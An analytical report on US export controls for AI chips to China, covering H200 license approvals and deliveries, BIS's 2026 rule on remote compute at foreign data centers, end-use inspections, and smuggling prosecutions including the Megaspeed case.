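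Approval therefore covered about a quarter of the chips requested. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, separates some of the approvals by supplier, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* gives totals for several companies:

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | About 75,000 | About 150,000 |
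| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Split not reported | Split not reported | 43,000 |
| BYD | Split not reported | Split not reported | 4,000 |

The other approved buyers account for the remaining 358,000 or so. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests a limit on how many chips each buyer can order from each supplier, although the January rule doesn't set one. ByteDance and Tencent could each order twice that many by buying from both Nvidia and AMD.

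Under the 50% cap, AMD's three approvals in the table, about 225,000 chips in total, would require 450,000 MI325Xs shipped in the United States. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, but at a guessed price of $15,000 each, 450,000 chips would have brought in $6.75 billion. AMD's revenue from all its AI chips worldwide was a little over $5 billion in 2024. Most MI325X sales probably came later, so the comparison is loose, but a US total that large would be surprising. BIS may have judged each application separately, or approved more than AMD could lawfully ship.

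Nvidia probably had more room under the cap. Even if it received all the other approvals, for about 655,000 chips, it would need to have shipped only 1.3 million H200s in the United States. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in October 2025 that Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and the H200. The full request for 3.4 million chips would have required shipping 6.8 million in the United States, so the cap alone would have ruled out much of it.

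Almost a third of the approved chips, 272,000, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list doesn't by itself put a company under the January rule's ban, which covers anyone who meets the EAR's definition of a military end user. BIS had to decide whether each company's actual work supports China's armed forces. The committee's figures don't show how BIS decided.

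### How many chips arrived

Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers than BIS approved. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told the House committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. H200 sales to Chinese buyers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter ending that month, or less than about $0.9 billion, according to a New York Times investigation that The Business Times reprinted as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

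In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. At $27,000 each, that equals about 89,000 H200s. The previous quarter adds 33,000 at most, for a total of perhaps 90,000 to 120,000. This is only an estimate, because the price varied with order size. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also notes that the $2.4 billion may include products other than the H200. AMD's deliveries are unknown.

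The CNA report is roughly consistent with this estimate for mainland China. One of its sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. But two other people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong and that Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

The second figure, 600,000 chips, is hard to reconcile with the rest. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's reported sales to China for the quarter. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so they would already have needed licenses. If they had passed through the United States, they would also have produced about $4 billion in tariffs since July, when Kessler called exports minimal. Nvidia may still own the chips and not yet have counted them as sales, or the number may be wrong.

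On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, but Beijing's limits, the scandal over Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive and growing scrutiny in Washington could each explain the halt. Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

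### The empty offices

The clearest evidence about BIS's vetting comes from the New York Times investigation that The Business Times reprinted. Reporters visited the listed addresses of two Chinese firms that BIS had approved to handle H200s. The address for New Matrix, then 17 months old, was an unfinished office in a Beijing industrial park, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The park's managers had no record of the company. Maginfra's address was a small locked room with a few desks, and receptionists in the building hadn't heard of the company.

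Corporate records link two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of the server maker Inspur, which is also on the list, because the two share staff and patents. Mast called both firms fake and said they were fronts for smuggling.

An empty office doesn't prove smuggling, because BIS had approved both firms to build the chips into servers for other customers, and a company can rent factory space far from its registered address. Still, a reporter's visit raised questions that the license review either missed or considered unimportant.

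The rule requires the applicant to describe the ultimate consignee's screening procedures and physical security, but not those of an intermediate firm that assembles the servers. An assembler mainly has to stay off the Entity List and avoid military work. BIS's rule on companies at least half-owned by listed firms, which it suspended in November 2025, might not have covered these two firms either, because the reported links are mostly shared people, patents and investors.

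The Times also found that some of the final buyers had military connections. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology operates partly from a data center owned by Range, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors, and several of its executives are relatives of Range's founder. Another licensed buyer, Shanghai Jiatang, grew out of a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military.

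### The argument over licensed sales

Kessler defended the policy in January by saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Officials also said the chips were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Supporters hoped that Chinese developers would keep relying on Nvidia's hardware and software and have less reason to build up domestic suppliers. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some want looser controls to increase Chinese reliance on American companies, while others fear that American chips would fill gaps China can't yet fill itself.

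Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, and by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip server cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. But the plan to make China dependent on U.S. chips needed Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing limited imports to avoid that dependence. The policy also raised little revenue. Even if Nvidia paid the full duty on $2.4 billion of chips, the U.S. government collected about $0.6 billion that quarter.

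The H200 is "generations behind" only in comparison with Nvidia's own products. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei's newest AI chip still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 would therefore improve on the best chips China makes, even though American companies have moved on to faster ones.

Critics mainly fear that the sales will help China's military and AI companies. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's bill on chip export licenses, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Axios says the bill would give Congress the power to block such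 exports.

Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. He puts Huawei's likely output at 1% to 2% of that, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000. By TPP, one B300 equals about three and a half H200s, so the 879,868 approved chips would equal about 250,000 B300s, roughly two to four times Huawei's output for the year. The 90,000 or so H200s sold in the last quarter equal about 25,000 B300s, between a fifth and a third of Huawei's output for the year.

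The critics were right that the approvals were large enough to matter, but Beijing prevented most of their effect. We can learn little from the low deliveries about whether the license conditions work. There is no public evidence of a licensed H200 in military use, but the chips have been in China for only a few months, and outsiders would have few ways to find out.

The vetting is easier to judge. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department did a serious national security review, given how many chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list. Commerce replied that its licensing follows the January rule and its added national security requirements. Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" after more than half a year of review. The cap and the smaller number of approved chips support Nvidia's claim of limited volumes, but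 the empty offices cast doubt on its claim of strict conditions.

If Beijing admits the chips reported to be in Hong Kong, Chinese companies could receive several times as many H200s as they have so far. BIS could no longer rely on a laboratory test or a US border crossing. It could still revoke a license before the chips change hands, but after that it would depend mainly on the buyers' promises.

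## Controls on how delivered chips are used

BIS can control a chip after delivery without relying only on the buyer's promises. A change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, so a data center can need a license to put its servers to a new use even if they are not moved. Section 744.24 of the EAR, the core of the November 2026 rule, uses this principle to limit how much computing power data centers abroad can provide to Chinese companies without a license.

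### Why BIS turned to rented chips

In 2023, BIS began requiring licenses for chips shipped "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, but it did not say whether this covered a foreign data center that kept the chips and rented them to such a company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and data centers there sold computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the chips.

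The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, with about 2,300 chips, and a Shanghai company called INF Tech was to use them. At about 40,000 TPP per chip, the racks total about 92 million TPP, equivalent to about 5,800 H200s. That is 5% or 6% of the licensed H200s Nvidia appears to have delivered to China by late October 2026. The total for all such contracts is much harder to estimate, because operators rarely name their customers.

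BIS (2026) says it aims to keep companies from getting around the limits on shipments "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

### When a data center needs a license

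Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not HBM sold separately. A shipper needs a license if it knows the goods are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, which in practice mostly means China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

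The limit allows at most 757 H200s. If they come in eight-chip servers, it allows at most 94 servers, which total 11.9 million TPP. For GB200 racks of 72 chips each, the maximum is four.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice as much without a license. The comparison is loose because that rule's exception limited everything the buyer imported, while section 744.24 counts only the capacity available to restricted companies. A data center with 50,000 H200s and no Chinese customers is therefore unaffected.

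With 757 H200s, a Chinese company can still train a good model that is smaller than the leading ones, or run an existing model for many users. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as the H200. That run would take about five months on 757 H200s. The leading developers now use far larger clusters, so the limit probably stops a Chinese company from training a top model at one rented site without a license.

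An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network. If an operator has 500 H200s in Dublin and 500 in Frankfurt and offers them to a Chinese customer as one pool, it has crossed the threshold of 757 H200s, even though each site is below it.

A Chinese company could apparently stay under the limit by renting 750 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators, unless it connected the sites closely enough to make them "linked". Training one model across distant sites is slow and difficult, so this gap is more useful for running models than for training them.

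Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't made clear whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. How the limit applies to part-time use is also unsettled. The definition counts chips rather than hours, so on a literal reading, a customer that uses 800 H200s for one day a month exceeds the limit, while a customer that uses 700 all year doesn't.

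#### Customers of customers

The word "for" extends the control to indirect access. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes a data center whose non-Chinese customer trains or helps train AI models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one.

The last case could be very broad. Suppose a Dutch software company rents 1,000 H200s in Dublin and provides its AI model to a bank in Shanghai. The Dublin data center may then be providing computing power "for" the bank, but it isn't clear how many of the 1,000 chips count. If the bank accounts for 2% of the model's use, a sensible count would be 20 chips, and a cautious one would be all 1,000. A data center also can't normally see who buys its customers' products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may need to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

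### What the supplier must find out and pass on

The supplier's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If Super Micro ships servers to Dublin in December 2026 and the data center first seeks a Chinese customer a year later, the original shipment is still lawful.

However, BIS expects the supplier to get enough information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't provide it, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. This is stricter than the general rules, under which a supplier that has seen nothing suspicious can usually go ahead.

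The screening question covers more companies than the license requirement does. If a Beijing fund owns 15% of a Singapore startup, the investment should come up in screening, although the startup probably has no Chinese parent. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, a company with no majority Chinese shareholder could still count as restricted.

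A supplier that ships without a license must also send the recipient a notice and keep a record of it. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice must include the 12 million TPP limit, the need for BIS authorization before a later change to a prohibited use, and the duty to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. An operator always knows its direct customers, but it may not know US law. Criminal penalties require a willful violation, and an operator with the notice on file will struggle to claim that it broke the law by accident.

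Under the de minimis exemption, the EAR normally don't cover a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS doesn't allow this exemption here if the reexporter knows of the prohibited use, so putting H200s in a foreign company's server doesn't free them from the control.

### A new customer takes a data center over the limit

Suppose an Irish company runs a data center in Dublin with 2,000 H200s, which it bought from Super Micro in 2025 without needing a license. European companies rent most of them. In January 2027 the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker rents 320. In March a game developer in Shenzhen asks to rent 480.

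| Customer | H200s | Aggregate TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carmaker's subsidiary | 320 | 5,066,240 |
| Game developer | 480 | 7,599,360 |
| Both together | 800 | 12,665,600 |
| Limit | 757 | 12,000,000 |

Neither customer exceeds the limit alone. But the control refers to access by "companies", plural, so a cautious operator would add their access together. On that count, the new customer puts the data center 665,600 TPP over the limit.

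The use of the servers changes from permitted to prohibited even though no server moves, so the Irish company needs a license before it gives the game developer access. It can sign the contract first if the contract makes access depend on the license, just as Nvidia can sign a sale before it has permission to ship. It could also offer the developer 432 chips instead of 480. The two customers would then have 94 servers between them, just under the limit.

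If the Irish company connects the game developer without a license, it violates the EAR even though it is foreign and took no part in the original export. Super Micro isn't liable for its 2025 shipment, but new orders are also affected because the license requirement depends on how much computing power the whole data center provides to restricted companies. Super Micro would need a license to ship one more server to Dublin, even if a French bank were going to use it.

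Losing access to new chips may worry operators more than a fine. BIS would find it hard to collect money from an Irish company with no American assets, but the company has to buy new chips every few years, and most of the good ones come from Nvidia and AMD.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS exempts computing power that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems". These are AI tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on users' behavior, such as the software that picks the next video in a social media app. Developers must have designed the tool, and customers must use it, exclusively for this purpose. The exemption doesn't cover tools that generate text, images, video or software, or tools that incorporate a model that does.

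Whoever relies on the exclusion must report to BIS the Chinese company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks made. ByteDance could use the exclusion to run TikTok's ranking software on several thousand H200s in Norway. But it couldn't also run a chatbot on them, and it might lose the exclusion if the ranking software used a language model to interpret videos. As more companies build generative models into their recommender systems, fewer of those systems will qualify.

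The exclusion is also hard to police. A customer can switch rented H200s from ranking videos to training a language model in an afternoon, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not notice. Power use and network traffic give some clues, since training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at once for weeks. The report at least gives BIS the names of the Chinese companies that claim the exclusion.

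### Ninety days for existing providers

Section 744.24 has no general exemption for existing customers. A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have obtained a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The executive order on export licensing gives the agencies up to 90 days to resolve an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline.

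BIS didn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman expects it to mean more than 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale also thinks BIS had that figure in mind. A data center operator that rents 500 H200s to a Chinese company could therefore probably continue without a license, but it can't be sure.

It also isn't clear what law an operator breaks if it misses the deadline. If a Malaysian data center rented 5,000 H200s to ByteDance in 2025 and still does so in the same way, the use of the chips hasn't changed, so there may be no new in-country transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. This may be why BIS threatens future restrictions instead of declaring the service illegal. BIS could, for example, add the operator to the Entity List.

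In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told "bona fide" data center operators that the guidance didn't require them to stop using their chips "until further notice". The November rule appears to be that notice for operators with large Chinese customers.

### Five countries where location is enough

Section 744.24 depends on who uses the chips, but BIS added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that depends only on where the chips go. A supplier therefore needs a license to send one H200 to a Malaysian hospital. A sale between Malaysian companies also requires a license. The government can add more countries to the list.

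Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients must file a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity, and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review. These reports give BIS a running list of which American companies hold which chips in these countries, which it didn't get when shipments needed no license.

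American companies are not exempt from section 744.24. Microsoft could receive H200s in Malaysia without a license, but it would need one to rent 800 of them to ByteDance.

BIS's approach to an application now depends on the buyer's country, its parent and its customers:

| Recipient | License needed? | Review policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data center abroad that provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Yes, with few exceptions | Case by case |
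| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless it has US headquarters or a US parent | Case by case |
| A buyer in the UAE | Yes, unless BIS has approved it | Presumption of approval |
| A buyer in Saudi Arabia, Vietnam or another D:1 or D:4 country | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| A buyer in China or with a Chinese parent | Yes | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some sales of H200-class chips |

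A bank in Singapore therefore faces a less favorable review than a bank in Vietnam, although Singapore is a close American security partner. BIS is concerned about diversion, so when it reviews an application, it considers how well each of the five countries enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS.

This gives the five governments a reason to help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

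### Earlier assurances, and the Gulf

BIS had a different way of supervising foreign data centers until November 2026. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a program in October 2024 that approved a data center once, so American suppliers could send it chips without a license for each order. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, access restrictions and cybersecurity, report to the US government, and accept inspections by its officials. BIS could limit how many chips a data center received and ask the host government for assurances.

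The conditions also covered ownership and staff. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 requires a credible plan or a track record on physical, cyber and personnel security, and no ties to military or military-intelligence users. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule divided the program into "universal" and "national" approvals, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). National approvals capped the chips each country could receive, and universal approvals restricted where a company could place its computing power. The November 2026 rule abolished both, but BIS kept the older, general validated end-user program.

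The main advantage of the abolished program was that operators agreed to inspections in exchange for approval. Section 744.24 doesn't give BIS a similar right to enter a data center. Suppliers do most of the checking, and they have to ask awkward questions of customers they want to keep. BIS can still require inspections as a condition of an individual license, but a German data center that reports few or no Chinese customers doesn't have to apply for a license.

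For large projects in the Gulf, the US government has negotiated terms with individual companies. Axios reported in December 2024 that Microsoft's license to ship chips to a facility it ran in the United Arab Emirates required the company to keep out staff from embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List. Microsoft ran the facility under its partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

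The department didn't publish these requirements, so outsiders know very little about the rules for two of the largest chip purchases outside the United States, though they know a good deal about the rules for a data center with 800 H200s rented to Chinese companies. Both companies are still subject to section 744.24, so they would need a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. By TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 120,000 H200s, or roughly 160 times that limit.

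#### How the UAE is treated

On July 14, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of the Country Groups that face more restrictions and into A:5, a group of close partners. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted approved recipients. These include UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other companies can apply to be added.

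G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are on the list for only 270 days, until around April 10, 2027. To stay on it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval like everyone else.

Law firms differ on how the November rule affected this arrangement. Holland & Knight lists the UAE alongside the five countries with new license requirements. A&O Shearman says that a license is needed only where the July rule would already have required one, and that BIS will presume approval. A&O Shearman's version fits the July rule better. With the worldwide license requirement gone, BIS probably had to name the UAE separately to keep the July arrangement in place. For most buyers the result is the same under both descriptions. An unapproved bank in Dubai, for example, needs a license either way.

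### Whether BIS can regulate rented chips

BIS said in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, an engineer in Shanghai can log in to a server in Singapore and receive results while the chip stays in Singapore.

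BIS began to qualify this position in May 2025. In a policy statement summarized in the 2025 Mondaq article, it called supplying chips to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. The concern was still what the customer might do with the model. Most companies believed that a Chinese retailer with no military connections could rent as many chips as it wanted.

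Supporters of the new rule can argue that section 744.24 regulates the hardware, not the service, because it requires a license when someone ships the hardware or changes its end use. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers in-country transfers, so BIS arguably has power over a change of end use. On this view, the 2009 opinion can still be correct because the engineer's login isn't an export. The transfer occurs when the operator decides to use its chips for a Chinese company.

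But almost any service could become a transfer in this way. A data center uses its chips by renting them out, and that use is the same whether the tenant is French or Chinese. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access through cloud services, apparently because the agency thought it needed the power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. BIS's support for the bill weakens the case that it already has the power, but doesn't settle the question, because an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

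The 90-day deadline is the part of the rule most open to challenge, because BIS can't easily claim that a transfer has occurred when an operator keeps the same tenants on the same servers. But a company would struggle to challenge it in court, because Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from the usual judicial review of agency action. The company could still argue that BIS went beyond the statute altogether, or challenge the deadline as a defense if BIS tried to punish it. Few companies that depend on BIS for licenses would want to be the first to try either.

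#### Old contracts that BIS now calls violations

BIS also claims that some rentals were illegal long before November 2026. In the introduction to the new rule, it argues that the word "for" in the 2023 license requirement always covered not only direct delivery but also cases where the Chinese company buys the chips, directly or through someone else, or is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the data center's total computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should voluntarily disclose the violation.

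Suppose a data center in Johor bought 3,000 H100s in 2024 and, before they arrived, signed a contract to rent 2,000 of them to ByteDance. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a license to ship the chips. If ByteDance had rented only 1,400, the shipment would have been lawful without one.

Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", and the National Law Review article on the toaster mocks them as a retroactive ban. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the critics, as does the 2023 wording, which didn't mention remote users or a 50% line. When BIS issued the 2023 rule, it also asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies that used foreign cloud services, which suggests it hadn't yet settled the matter.

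Some evidence also supports BIS's position. "For" is broader than "to", and BIS could have written "to" if it meant only deliveries. Nvidia reportedly refused to supply cloud companies above the 50% line even before the November rule, which suggests that at least one large seller was already applying a similar limit. BIS's 2023 question about cloud services could have been about customers below that line.

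The dispute matters because a company can owe a civil fine even for an unknowing violation, and BIS generally has five years to impose one. The Johor supplier could face a case until 2029 over its 2024 shipment. Voluntary disclosure usually reduces the penalty. But a data center operator that reports an old contract with ByteDance would be admitting to something a court might not consider a violation, possibly while BIS is still deciding whether the operator can keep ByteDance as a customer.

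## Finding chips diverted after delivery

Much of what BIS knows about a chip's destination comes from an end-use statement. In this signed document, the buyer states where the chips will be and what they will be used for, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. Diversion means moving the chips to a user or place that the authorization doesn't cover.

Even without inspections, the statement has some value. A buyer that lies in it gives prosecutors written evidence, and a seller that collected it can show that it asked. The statement is less effective as a deterrent. Suppose a middleman can make $1 million by diverting 100 H200s worth $2.7 million. The largest civil fine on a deal of that size is twice its value, or $5.4 million, so the fine should deter him only if he sees at least a nearly one-in-five chance of paying it. If he works through a shell company with no American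 assets, he may expect never to pay it.

The promise also gets weaker as the chips change hands. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and distributors, and the distributors mostly supply resellers, many of them small. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they knew it meant to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing documents is mainly useful for confirming that American companies don't sell directly to banned customers, since a capable smuggler can forge papers and hide behind other companies.

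### Checks on the ground

BIS can send officials to visit a buyer. In a pre-license check, they assess whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods before BIS decides on the application. In a post-shipment verification, they look for the goods after delivery. Officials making a pre-license visit to New Matrix's registered address in Beijing would presumably have found the same unfinished office that reporters did.

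BIS stations about a dozen export control officers at US embassies and consulates to check on exports after delivery, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. In China, the Ministry of Commerce must agree to any visit. Under an October 2022 policy, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which ends the company's access to license exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving it to the Entity List.

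The same BIS officers check chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and every other kind of controlled product. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and it made about 1,500 end-use checks across all these products in fiscal 2023. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which is about what Nvidia's data center business sells in nine hours at its latest quarterly rate. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough.

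The job is easier than the comparison makes it look, because AI chips sit in large groups and an inspector only needs to check a sample. Suppose a data center should hold 2,000 H200s but 200 are missing. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

Checking chips against a list of serial numbers works only if the inspector has a good list and the serial numbers are genuine. BIS's license and export records show how many chips a company has received in total, which may differ from what it holds now. The EAR don't generally require inventory logs. The data center program that BIS abolished in November 2026 did require them, along with reports twice a year.

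The serial numbers can also be fake. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replicas with copied labels in place of servers that had already gone to China. An inspector can detect such replicas by switching the machine on and verifying the chip's identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it, though that takes longer than reading a label.

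Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, so that inspectors don't have to travel. Data centers already replace faulty chips regularly. Staff at an American supercomputing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

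### Smuggling prosecutions

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the two departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases. The amounts and dates below are prosecutors' allegations.

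*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Los Angeles prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California in August 2025 with smuggling Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. The first alleged shipment was in October 2022, the month of the first AI chip controls and almost three years before the charges. The last was in July 2025. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) values the shipments at tens of millions of dollars.

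The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker, including a co-founder. Reports of the case use two totals. *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, distinguishes about $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary from $510 million that prosecutors say went on to China. They date the $510 million to a few weeks in April and May 2025, about ten months before the charges.

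*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of the servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. A supplier could have noticed this without visiting the country.

On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. Some of the servers contained A100 and H100 chips, and others contained the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, graphics cards that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers but that are fast enough for the controls to cover. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025,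 so at least some of the alleged shipments took place in the 20 months before the arrest.

In all three cases, investigators worked backward from shipping and payment records. This produces evidence for court, but by then the chips have usually been running in China for months, and a conviction doesn't bring them back.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, rented out its Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips also went to China.

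Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It hasn't announced any charges.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses, but it didn't say how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed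 has denied smuggling.

In late November, Bloomberg reported that it had found a serial number in Chinese loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. According to Thomas in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*, the number belonged to a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, although the United States has never allowed Blackwell exports to China. The company that pledged the rack as collateral provides services to Megaspeed. Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got there or whether Megaspeed was involved.

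On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS didn't claim that any diversion had occurred, and it doesn't have to prove diversion to list a company. Alibaba called the listing of its Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

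The listing came 17 months after BIS agents visited Megaspeed, and a staff shortage may not be the only reason for the delay. Thomas's *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit* cites an Axios report that President Trump approved tougher action on suspected smuggling at least three times in 2026 and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed it. Commerce disputed part of that account. House Democrats have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the joint statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

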